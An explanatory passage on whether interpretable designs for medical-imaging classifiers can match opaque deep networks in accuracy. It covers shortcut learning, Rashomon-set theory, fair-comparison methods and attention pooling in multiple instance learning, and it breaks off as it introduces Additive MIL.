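# Accuracy and Interpretability in Clinical Deep-Learning Classifiers: Whether Transparent Designs Can Match Opaque Ones

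## How a diagnostic neural network works and why its reasons are hard to see

Diagnostic classifiers are computer programs that estimate the probability of a disease from a scan, tissue slide, heart tracing or patient record. For images, the most accurate are usually deep neural networks, which carry out long chains of simple arithmetic steps. A network learns the settings for these steps from labelled cases instead of following rules written by a doctor or programmer. Radiology departments increasingly use these networks to help read mammograms, find lung nodules and flag bleeding in the brain. The output is typically a number, such as "pneumothorax, 0.88", with no explanation of how the network produced it.

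*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review written for radiologists, reports that people have traditionally expected models to diagnose less accurately if hospital staff can inspect their reasoning, but that researchers increasingly contest this trade-off. To judge the dispute, one has to know which parts of a network people can and cannot follow.

### From pixels to a probability

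The example here is DenseNet-121, a standard network design, applied to a frontal chest X-ray of a patient who may have a pneumothorax, a lung collapsed by air that has leaked between it and the chest wall. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used this design on X-rays from three American hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, and DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used it to detect COVID-19 in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.

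Software first shrinks the film to 224 × 224 pixels, or 50,176 positions. The encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers, then processes these pixels in layers. Each layer slides small filters across the image. A filter multiplies neighbouring values by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative sums with zero. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers respond to combinations of the earlier layers' outputs. Over successive layers, the image gets coarser and each part is described by more numbers. The encoder outputs a 7 × 7 grid with 1,024 numbers for each cell.

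The next step is pooling. The network averages each of the 1,024 numbers over the 49 cells, so that one list, the embedding, describes the whole film. The last layer multiplies every number in the embedding (h) by a weight (w) and adds the products to a constant (b). The result is the logit, the raw score for the disease:

z = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄h₁₀₂₄

The sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the logit z into a probability p. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. Adding 1 to the logit multiplies the odds of disease by about 2.7. DeGrave and colleagues built their network to compute fifteen logits, one for COVID-19 and one for each of fourteen other findings.

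Training sets the weights. For each of many thousands of films, the software compares the network's output with the film's label and shifts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers usually start with an encoder already trained to classify everyday photographs. The procedure never rewards the encoder for producing numbers that match findings a radiologist would name.

### Where the readable reason disappears

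The last steps of this chain are easy to follow because averaging and weighted sums are both linear. Anyone with access to the model can split the logit into 49 contributions, one for each cell of the grid, and colour the film to show them. The earlier steps are harder to follow because nobody knows what most of the 1,024 numbers stand for, and the numbers in one cell depend on an area of the film much wider than that cell.

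In *The Allure of Simplicity*, a philosophical paper on medical machine learning, Grote (2023) gives three causes of this opacity, including the network's size. Zech and colleagues' DenseNet-121 had 6,963,081 parameters, and newer models have billions. Another cause is that developers build in no explicit medical knowledge, so no part of the network is assigned to the pleural line, the thin edge of a collapsed lung.

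The remaining cause Grote gives is nonlinearity. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. If the second input is 0, raising the first from 0 to 1 changes nothing. If the second input is 1, the same rise lifts the output from 0 to 1. The first input therefore has no fixed importance, because its effect depends on the second. After a hundred layers of such steps, the effect of one pixel can depend on nearly all the others.

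Features are also spread over many components. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, give an example from the vision transformer, a newer kind of encoder that cuts the image into patches and uses units called attention heads to set how much each patch counts. They examined all 144 heads of one such network and found one whose behaviour is easy to describe. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, it gave the top-left corner, where hospitals stamp text, more than twice the weight it gave the centre. When they painted over the corner with imitation tissue, the head's weight on the lungs rose by half in those 123 films and stayed the same in the others.

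They then switched the head off in a classifier trained on chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 10 of 200 films, and no more often in films where the head had favoured the corner than in the others. Switching off three heads at once changed 20 diagnoses, again with no difference between the groups. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the corner text travels through more components than they had found. The classifier may instead have made little use of the text to begin with, and their experiment does not show which explanation is right. In either case, knowing exactly what one component did was not enough to explain a diagnosis.

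### Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC

Comparing an inspectable model with an opaque one requires a measure of accuracy, and three such measures are common. Here are nine invented patients, four with a pneumothorax and five without.

| Patient | True state | Model's probability | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pneumothorax | 0.92 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Pneumothorax | 0.81 | Yes | Yes |
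| C | Pneumothorax | 0.64 | Yes | Yes |
| D | Healthy | 0.58 | Yes | Yes |
| E | Healthy | 0.41 | No | Yes |
| F | Pneumothorax | 0.35 | No | Yes |
| G | Healthy | 0.22 | No | No |
| H | Healthy | 0.15 | No | No |
| I | Healthy | 0.06 | No | No |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag. At a threshold of 0.5, sensitivity is three out of four, or 75%, and specificity is four out of five, or 80%. If the threshold is lowered to 0.3, the model also flags patient F, who is diseased, and patient E, who is healthy, so sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity drops to 60%.

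AUROC is the chance that a random diseased patient scores higher than a random healthy one, so it does not depend on the threshold. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. The diseased patient scores higher in 18 of them (F scores below D and E), so the AUROC is 18/20 = 0.90.

A model can rank patients better than chance and still be useless at its chosen threshold. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested models that take an image and a question and answer in words. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, answered "no" to all 432 films with a pneumothorax and all 432 without one, giving it a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%. Yet when they ranked the films by the model's score for "yes", the AUROC was 0.586. It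 was 0.641 for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which also found no cases. If a publication calls two models "comparable" on AUROC alone, readers still can't tell how many patients each would miss in use.

### Transparent designs and post hoc explanations

Developers can add explanations for clinicians after training a model or design the model to be interpretable from the start. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a trained, opaque model. In radiology it is usually a saliency map, a coloured overlay that marks the regions said to have driven the prediction. Another method, LIME, repeatedly hides parts of the image, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. These methods do not change the network, so its accuracy stays the same. However, the explanation may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect what the network actually computed, and saliency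 maps have failed some tests of this.

A transparent design is a model that computes its prediction from parts a person can inspect. The explanation is therefore part of the calculation, and the remaining doubt is about accuracy. Grote distinguishes two variants. Strong interpretability by design uses a simple model throughout, such as a logistic regression (a weighted sum of named inputs, passed through a sigmoid) or a decision tree. Moderate interpretability by design combines deep learning with interpretable components. For the chest X-ray, a moderate design could keep the encoder and replace the pooling step or the last layer with something a radiologist can read.

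Grote doubts that a regression or a decision tree could replace a leading deep network on a task it performs extremely well, and is more hopeful about the moderate variant. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is more optimistic and denies that opaque models are necessarily more accurate. Grote treats this as an empirical claim that new models could refute.

The boundaries between the categories are not sharp. A decision tree with enough branches is also hard to follow, and Grote asks whether an attention map built into the last layers of a network really differs from one placed on top of it. Much of a moderate design also remains opaque, because the encoder still turns pixels into numbers whose meaning nobody can name.

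Designs also differ in what they make visible. Wang, Karaman and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, worked from the tasks of medical imaging and separated several things a user might want, among them the location of the evidence, its physical meaning and the way the model arrives at its output. For the patient with the suspected pneumothorax, a model or an added method might show:

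- where the evidence lies, for example by marking the top of the left lung;
- which finding it is, by giving a score for "visible pleural line" before the diagnosis, as a concept bottleneck does;
- which past case it resembles, by setting the film beside a prototype, a learned reference example;
- how the parts add up, by listing what each region or finding contributed to the logit.

These cannot substitute for one another. As Grote puts it, saliency maps show clinicians "where to look but not what to see". For example, a map that highlights the upper lung does not show whether the model responded to the pleural line or to a tube in the same place.

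Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* that transparency is a relationship between a model and its users, so a display that is clear to an engineer may be useless to a surgeon. They reviewed 68 studies of transparent models for medical images and found that only 3 included an evaluation with end users.

A written rationale can mislead just as a picture can. The two models that missed every pneumothorax in Kale and Bajwa's test produced fluent explanations that listed the signs of a collapsed lung as absent.

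### Shortcut learning

The difficulty of seeing a model's reasons matters more because high accuracy does not guarantee that the model relied on signs of the disease. In shortcut learning, a model uses a cue that accompanies the diagnosis in the training data but has only an indirect medical connection with it, or none.

Zech and colleagues documented the problem in 2018. They trained DenseNet-121 to detect pneumonia on films from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of films were labelled as pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. The AUROC was 0.931 on new films from the two sites together, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on the sites separately. The combined figure is higher because AUROC compares patients with pneumonia to patients without it, and most of these pairs in the mixed test set match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH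 patient without it. Recognising the hospital is enough to rank those pairs correctly. Ranking films by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital was right on 99.95% of NIH films, helped by the metal markers that technicians place in the corner to show left and right.

At a third hospital system, in Indiana, the pneumonia model's AUROC fell to 0.815. With thresholds set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the model wrongly flagged 29% of the films without pneumonia at the two training sites and 77% in Indiana. The Indiana set contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so its AUROC is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885).

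A further experiment gives more direct evidence of the cause. Zech and colleagues drew training sets of equal size and equal overall pneumonia rate, varying only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When the rate was the same at both sites, the model scored 0.739 on new films from those sites and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new films from those sites and 0.641 on films from Indiana. The shortcut raised accuracy in the tests a developer would run but lowered it at a new hospital.

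DeGrave and colleagues found the same pattern in 2020 in COVID-19 classifiers built, like many at the time, with positive and negative films from different sources. The models lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals. Swapping the left–right markers between one positive and one negative film lowered the positive film's logit by 5.63 and raised the negative film's by 13.85, multiplying the negative film's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that tests at outside hospitals catch only some shortcuts. For instance, a network can recognise a patient's sex on films from any hospital, so a model that relies on sex may still perform well at a new one without detecting the disease any better.

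Newer models still have this problem. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, and in a widely used NIH collection, many films labelled "pneumothorax" show a drain. Kale and Bajwa trained a linear probe, a single weighted sum like the last layer described above, on the internal state from which the medical model Lingshu-7B produces its answer. The probe detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.786, which fell to 0.598 when they kept only the positive films without a visible drain. The size of the drop is uncertain because only 92 such films remained and they were identified using a model, but all four models they probed showed a drop.

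On another dataset, where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, the probe for Lingshu reached 0.851. This suggests that the model's internal state contains information about the disease as well as the drain. It is not proof, because the outlines don't show whether a drain is also present.

The effect of drains on classifier performance also varies between models. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested the encoder of MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text, and measured an AUROC of 0.840 on films with drains and 0.812 on films without. They cite an older DenseNet-121 that scored 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without. The true gap for MedCLIP may be larger or smaller than they measured, because three of the five films they checked by eye showed an unlabelled drain.

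Shortcuts also appear outside chest imaging. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, screened thousands of words for image properties that push a model's answer up or down. They applied the method to OpenFlamingo, a family of open models, when it was asked whether a skin lesion is malignant. Two of the high-ranking concepts corresponded to the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy. Drawing purple dots on generated pictures of plain skin raised the predicted probability of cancer. Including worked examples in the prompt removed this effect on lighter skin but not on darker skin. A face or scalp in the background lowered the prediction. For chest X-rays, the method picked out pacemaker wires and ECG leads, but Janizek and colleagues did not edit any films to confirm that these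 affected the model's answers.

This matters when a hospital compares models, because part of an opaque model's AUROC on films from its own hospital may come from drains, ink or corner markers. A transparent model that scores lower there may have lost nothing of medical value. However, simplicity alone does not prevent this problem. DeGrave and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to the 1,024 embedding numbers of an encoder trained only on everyday photographs. Its weights could be read directly, but the gap between its results at familiar and new hospitals was at least as large as the full network's.

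## What theory says about losing accuracy, and what a fair test needs

The belief that transparency costs accuracy has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose a developer can choose any model from a large family of networks, and the transparent designs are the members of that family that meet an extra condition, such as "the score must be a sum of one contribution per region". A developer who ignores the condition can still choose any of the transparent models. The best model in the whole family is therefore at least as accurate as the best transparent one. If F is the whole family, T the transparent subset and R(f) the error rate of model f on future patients, then

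lowest R(f) in F ≤ lowest R(f) in T

Dziugaite and Ben-David (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a restriction on the models a learner may choose from, without having to define the word. The best model under this restriction can match the best model overall but cannot beat it. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. For example, a model that predicts through named clinical findings need not lose any accuracy if those findings contain everything the image reveals about the diagnosis.

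The inequality also applies to the best possible models, not the ones developers train on a limited number of films with an imperfect procedure.

### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

Learning theory splits a trained model's error into parts. Some error is unavoidable, because the image does not fully determine the diagnosis. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three further parts:

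- Approximation error is the gap between the best possible rule and the best model in the chosen family.
- Estimation error, which the survey calls statistical error, arises because the model that looks best on a finite training set is usually not the best for future patients.
- Optimisation error arises because the training software stops at weights that are not the best even for the training set.

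The subset argument applies only to approximation error. Restricting the model family can raise approximation error and still lower total error, because a smaller family has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training set. The invented error rates below, in percent, show how the better choice of family can depend on the amount of data.

| Source of error | Opaque, 500 films | Transparent, 500 films | Opaque, 50,000 films | Transparent, 50,000 films |
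|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Approximation | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Estimation | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Optimisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 13 | 14.5 |

Deep networks do not follow this pattern reliably. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that classical theory suggests learning should be impossible for some networks in practical use, yet very large networks do not necessarily make large errors on new data. A transparent design is therefore not guaranteed an advantage when films are scarce. The classical reasoning is more reliable when the encoder is fixed and training adjusts only the part on top of it, a case that *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) treats as ordinary supervised learning. Many transparent designs for medical images are built this way.

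Optimisation error can make transparent models less accurate than they could be. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin notes that conditions such as "use at most five rules" turn training into a hard search problem. CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, avoids that search by choosing one split at a time. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which CART rarely found a tree close to the best available. If a CART tree is less accurate than a neural network, the cause may be the way CART builds trees rather than a limit of decision trees themselves.

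### Rashomon sets

Rudin's main argument against a necessary trade-off starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman. In 2001, Breiman wrote that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f in a family that satisfies

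L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

Here L is the error on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest L, and θ is a small tolerance. If the best model is wrong on 12% of the training cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 13%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model family that falls in the set.

Rudin argued in 2018 that when this set is large and its models make varied predictions, it "probably contains" a model simple enough to read. A large set could still, in principle, consist entirely of complicated models.

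Semenova and colleagues worked out when the inference holds. In their simplest case, the simple models are a random sample of the complex family. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are near-best, a sample of 526 will almost certainly include at least one of them, since the chance of missing them all is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% are near-best, the sample must contain 5,156 models to have a similar chance of including one. They call this assumption artificial, because nobody picks interpretable models at random.

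A more realistic theorem replaces the assumption of random sampling with two conditions. Every near-best complex model must have a simple model close to it, and a small change in a model must produce only a small change in its error. If both hold, a large Rashomon set contains many simple models. However, developers cannot easily check these conditions for most methods and datasets.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, point to label noise, meaning outcomes that the inputs do not fully determine, as a reason to expect a large set of near-best models. If a model is wrong on 5% of cases and a random 20% of the labels are flipped, its measured error becomes 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23. The variance of its error on a single case, p(1 − p), rises from 0.048 to 0.177, so a finite dataset ranks models less reliably. Complex models then tend to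 fit the noise and do badly on held-out cases, so a sensible developer moves to a simpler family. A larger share of the models in a simpler family is near-best, so an even simpler near-best model is likely to exist.

They proved parts of this path, showing that more label noise raises the variance and that, under stated assumptions, shallower decision trees have larger Rashomon ratios. They also proved that noise in the inputs raises the ratio for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. They concede that the overall link between noise and large Rashomon sets is "mostly supported by experiments", which they ran on tabular data (named variables such as age or blood pressure).

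### Evidence from tabular data

Results on tabular data often fit the argument. Rudin and colleagues compared seven kinds of model on a credit-risk dataset with 23 variables. An eight-layer neural network reached an AUROC of 0.792, compared with 0.801 for logistic regression and 0.806 for a two-layer additive model, with a spread of about 0.025 over ten test folds. The models also relied on different variables, as expected with a large Rashomon set.

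The pattern has exceptions. In a comparison on nearly 100 benchmark datasets, which its authors summarized in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, a transparent model matched the opaque ones on almost 70% of the datasets and was less accurate on the rest. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, where the main transparent model trailed the best opaque one by less than 5% in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUROC on average. The review calls the gap modest, but 0.1 would be a large loss for a diagnostic test, because a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 doubles the share of patient pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

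### Whether the argument extends to images

None of these proofs covers deep networks that process images. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) also narrows the claim to noisy problems and classes computer vision as not noisy, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. The Rashomon effect may be weaker there, and Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate the field. Rudin and colleagues add that the Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated rule produces labels without noise.

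A rule of thumb from *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) supports the same conclusion. The paper recommends running several very different algorithms on a dataset, because similar results tend to go with a large Rashomon set. Results on raw pixels differ between algorithms, and in 2018 Rudin named image recognition as a field where the choice of algorithm affects performance.

Medical images are noisier than pictures of chairs. A large pneumothorax is plain on the film, but a diagnosis of pneumonia also depends on fever and blood tests, and no scan fully settles whether a small nodule will become cancer. This noise may well enlarge the Rashomon set, but it does not satisfy the other condition, that a simple model lies close to every good complex one. A decision tree that checks a handful of pixels cannot imitate a network that finds the edge of a collapsed lung wherever it appears in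 the image. Designs that keep the encoder can meet this condition more easily, because their readable part has to imitate only the opaque steps after the encoder. Experiments have to test whether it can do so without losing accuracy.

Image networks do show a Rashomon effect, but a less helpful one. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in random choices, such as the starting weights or the order of the training cases. Two of the datasets contained small pictures of clothing, animals and vehicles. Networks with similar accuracy disagreed on some cases. Even when two networks agreed, their attribution maps, which score how much each input counted, could differ. All the image networks shared one opaque design, so none of the equally good models was readable.

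Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, made the first attempt to compute a Rashomon set for images. They used networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with prototypes. The full set is beyond computation, so they froze the encoder and the prototypes and varied only the last layer's weights, w. Near the best weights, w*, the training loss rises roughly like a bowl, and the near-best settings fill an ellipsoid:

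½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ allowed rise in loss

The matrix H records how steeply the loss rises in each direction. To delete a prototype, the software searches the ellipsoid for a point where that prototype's weight is zero. If no such point exists, deleting the prototype would push the loss above the limit.

Donnelly and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorts skin lesions into seven types. Ten of its 21 prototypes duplicated others or did not focus on the lesion. Removing nine of them changed test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software reported that the tenth had to stay, and when the researchers removed it anyway and repeated the other deletions, accuracy fell to 57.9%. That prototype did not appear to track the lesion, so part of the 70.4% may have come from a shortcut. The experiment shows that one transparent design could be simplified, but it included no opaque model for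 comparison, so it cannot show whether the design was already less accurate than an opaque one.

### A study of both accuracy and understanding

The trade-off also requires that people understand transparent models better. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), tested this on two public-policy problems with tabular data, predicting which Portuguese students would fail their final year and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. They recruited 168 people who worked in education for the first problem and 168 who worked in real estate for the second.

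Each participant saw one transparent model, either a linear regression with its formula or a decision tree with its diagram, and one opaque model. The opaque model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. Some participants also saw a chart from SHAP, a post hoc method that assigns each variable a share of the prediction. Participants predicted the model's output for a given student or house, named the variable that mattered most to the model overall, and rated how well they understood the model.

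Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between opaque and transparent models on either task, and participants rated the transparent ones as more confusing. People did worst at naming the most important variable when they had the decision tree, and they often chose the variable at its root whether or not it was the right answer. Some participants misunderstood this task and named the variable that mattered most for the single case in front of them.

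On overall accuracy, the best opaque and best transparent models were within about one percentage point of each other in both problems. For houses, the gap was wider on a measure closer to practical use. Assessors can inspect only a quarter of the houses, so Bell and colleagues also measured the share of correct predictions among the 25% that each model ranked highest. The best opaque model, XGBoost, scored 0.85 and the best transparent one scored 0.78. However, participants saw a random forest instead of XGBoost, and it scored 0.78, the same as the decision tree. The study therefore didn't measure how well people understood the highest-scoring model for houses.

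The finding on understanding is also less precise than it sounds. Each group gave 160 answers per task. If the answers were independent and about half were correct, the 95% margin of error on a difference between groups would be about 11 percentage points. The study could therefore have missed a real advantage of several points for one kind of model.

### What a fair comparison requires

To isolate the effect of transparency on accuracy, researchers need to train both models on the same films, test them on the same patients and, where possible, use the same encoder. Otherwise a transparent model with a newer encoder may beat an older opaque network for reasons unrelated to its design. A hospital choosing a product also needs to compare the transparent model with the best opaque model it could obtain.

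Both models also need equal effort spent on tuning, which means choosing settings such as the learning rate. Rudin observes that tuning one algorithm can change results on structured data more than switching algorithms does, and that academic publishing rewards authors who tune their own method harder than its rivals. Rudin used this point to argue against opaque models, but inventors of transparent models have the same incentive.

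Developers should train each design several times and report the spread of results, because chance in training can change how a model behaves. The networks that Apicella and colleagues trained differed through chance alone. Rudin and colleagues cite work in which the random seed, the number that fixes the chance choices made in training, altered the behaviour of models for eye and skin images.

The comparison should also include external validation, a test on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. Without it, the worse model could score higher by relying on a shortcut like the one in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network.

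The remaining requirements concern chance in the test set. A paired confidence interval gives the range of plausible differences in performance between two models tested on the same patients. It is usually narrower than an interval that treats the patients as separate groups, because both models get many of the same cases right or wrong. A non-inferiority margin is the largest acceptable loss, and the transparent model passes only if the whole interval lies within it. The two invented tests below use a margin of 5 percentage points of sensitivity.

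| | Small test | Large test |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 2,000 |
| Found by both models | 81 | 1,640 |
| Found only by the opaque model | 9 | 160 |
| Found only by the transparent model | 5 | 120 |
| Sensitivity, opaque | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity, transparent | 86% | 88% |
| Loss of sensitivity (95% interval) | 4 points (−3.3 to 11.3) | 2 points (0.4 to 3.6) |
| Statistically significant? | No | Yes |
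| Within the 5-point margin? | Not shown | Yes |

In the small test the interval includes zero, so researchers could truthfully report "no significant difference", even though the same data are compatible with the transparent model missing 11 more patients in every 100. In the large test the transparent model is significantly worse, but the loss is almost certainly below 5 points. Developers must fix the margin before the test, because anyone who chose a margin of 12 points after seeing the small result could declare the two models equivalent.

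## Experiments that change only the pooling step: attention, gating and additive scores

One way to make a fair comparison is to replace only one part of a network. Pooling, the step that merges many embeddings into one, suits such experiments because researchers can change it and keep the same encoder, data and training procedure. It also matters for transparency because it largely determines whether a person can trace the final score back to particular places in the image.

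### Multiple instance learning on a pathology slide

A digitised tissue slide often has billions of pixels, too many for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into hundreds or thousands of patches and passes each one through the encoder separately. The label is usually a single diagnosis for the whole slide, with no marks to show which patches contain the disease. Multiple instance learning (MIL) is a way to train a network with such labels, treating the slide as a "bag" and its patches as "instances". The same method works for a CT or MRI scan, with the two-dimensional slices as instances.

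Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, write the standard assumption as

Y = max(y₁, y₂, …, y_K)

Here yₖ is the unknown label of patch k (1 for cancer, 0 for none) and Y is the label of the slide, so one cancerous patch makes the slide positive. The patches have no order in this formulation, so shuffling them must not change the prediction.

A network can pool either scores or embeddings. If it pools scores, it gives each patch a probability of disease and then combines these probabilities, so a pathologist can see what each patch contributed. However, the training data has no labels for individual patches, and Ilse and colleagues cite earlier work in which such patch scores were inaccurate. If the network pools embeddings, it merges them into one list of numbers and classifies that list. Earlier researchers had recommended this for accuracy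 on whole bags, but it doesn't show which patches mattered. Ilse and colleagues designed attention pooling to keep this accuracy and also identify the important patches.

### Max, mean and attention pooling

Let h₁ to h_K be the patch embeddings and z the pooled embedding. Max pooling takes the largest value that any patch has at each position m in the list, and mean pooling takes the average:

max: z_m = max(h₁ₘ, …, h_Kₘ)

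mean: z = (h₁ + … + h_K) / K

Suppose one patch in 1,000 has a value of 5 for some feature and the others have 0. Max pooling gives 5 and mean pooling gives 0.005. Max pooling keeps the rare signal but would also keep a 5 caused by a speck of dirt, while mean pooling dilutes both.

Attention pooling is a weighted average whose weights the network learns:

z = a₁h₁ + … + a_Kh_K

aₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

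sₖ = wᵀ tanh(V hₖ)

The matrix V turns the embedding into a shorter list of numbers, tanh squeezes each one to between −1 and 1, and the weights w combine them into a raw score s. The middle formula, softmax, turns the raw scores into positive weights that add to 1. If the unusual patch in the example has a raw score 7 points above all the others, its weight is 0.52 and the pooled value is about 2.6. Training adjusts V and w together with the rest of the network, using only the slide labels.

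Ilse and colleagues also proposed a gated version because tanh is nearly linear around zero. For example, tanh(0.1) is 0.0997 and tanh(0.5) is 0.46. If the numbers in V hₖ are small, the raw score is close to a plain weighted sum of the embedding, which cannot express a rule such as "attend to crowded nuclei, but only outside normal glands". The gated version multiplies each number by a second learned value between 0 and 1:

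sₖ = wᵀ (tanh(V hₖ) ⊙ sigm(U hₖ))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists position by position, and sigm is the sigmoid function. If tanh gives 0.46, a gate input of 3 lets 0.44 through and a gate input of −3 lets only 0.02 through. The gate allows one feature to switch another on or off, and some networks for patient records use it too. It changes how the network computes a patch's weight, but the result still shows one weight per patch, so the case for using the gate depends on accuracy.

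### The 2018 results

Ilse and colleagues tested the pooling methods on two small collections of tissue images. The breast collection had 58 images, each cut into 672 patches, and the task was to tell malignant images from benign ones. The colon collection had 100 images with patches centred on cell nuclei, and an image was positive if it contained at least one nucleus from an epithelial cell, the type of cell in which colon cancer starts. They ran ten-fold cross-validation five times, and the table gives the mean AUROC with its standard error.

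| Pooling | Breast (58 images) | Colon (100 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch scores, max | 0.612 ± 0.026 | 0.914 ± 0.010 |
| Patch scores, mean | 0.719 ± 0.019 | 0.866 ± 0.008 |
| Embeddings, max | 0.650 ± 0.013 | 0.918 ± 0.010 |
| Embeddings, mean | 0.796 ± 0.012 | 0.940 ± 0.010 |
| Embeddings, attention | 0.775 ± 0.016 | 0.968 ± 0.009 |
| Embeddings, gated attention | 0.799 ± 0.020 | 0.968 ± 0.010 |

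Attention scored 0.028 higher than mean pooling on the colon images, about twice the standard error of the difference, but 0.021 lower on the breast images. Ilse and colleagues note that the gate helped on the breast images, but the gain of 0.024 is smaller than the standard error of that difference (about 0.026). The gate changed nothing on the colon images. The standard errors also understate the uncertainty, since all five runs used the same 58 or 100 images.

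*Extreme Learning Machines for Attention-based Multiple Instance Learning in Whole-Slide Image Classification* (Krishnakumar, Baglio and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that supports the same conclusion. It used bags of up to 30 blood-cell images, and half of the bags contained exactly one erythroblast, an immature red cell that seldom appears in the bloodstream. Over 20 random splits of the data, adding the gate made no significant difference to accuracy, sensitivity, specificity or AUROC. Removing tanh lowered all four by about 4–5%, but this drop cannot be attributed to the attention weights alone, because the pooled embeddings had also passed through tanh and so changed when it was removed. Freezing most of the attention parameters at random starting values lowered performance by only 1–2%.

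Attention outperformed plain averaging in these tests by 15–25% on average across the four measures. Averaging should do worst when a bag contains a single rare cell. But the averaging model also had a simpler classifier, a logistic regression instead of a small neural network, so the pooling step may not explain the whole gap.

### Attention weights and evidence

Developers often display the attention weights as a heatmap and present the brightest patches as the reason for the diagnosis. An invented slide with three patches shows how this can mislead. A patch's "evidence" here is the score the classifier would give to its embedding alone, with positive scores favoring a cancer diagnosis and negative scores counting against it.

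| Patch | Attention weight | Evidence | Weight × evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | +3 | +0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | | +0.5 |

The logit is 0.5, which corresponds to a 0.62 probability of cancer. The heatmap is brightest at patch A, which is evidence against cancer. Patch B, which moved the prediction to cancer, has half the weight of A.

The last column is available for any attention network that ends in a single weighted sum. If the last layer has weights c and constant b, then

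logit = b + cᵀz = b + a₁(cᵀh₁) + … + a_K(cᵀh_K)

The networks that Ilse and colleagues used on tissue images have this form, with one linear layer after the pooling step. Each network's logit is therefore a sum of contributions, one from each patch, just as the DenseNet-121 logit is a sum of 49 contributions. Ilse and colleagues showed only the attention weights in their heatmaps, but they could have displayed these contributions without changing the network or its accuracy.

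In *Additive MIL* (2022), Javed, Juyal and colleagues at PathAI, a pathology software company, raised four objections to treating attention as a measure of importance.

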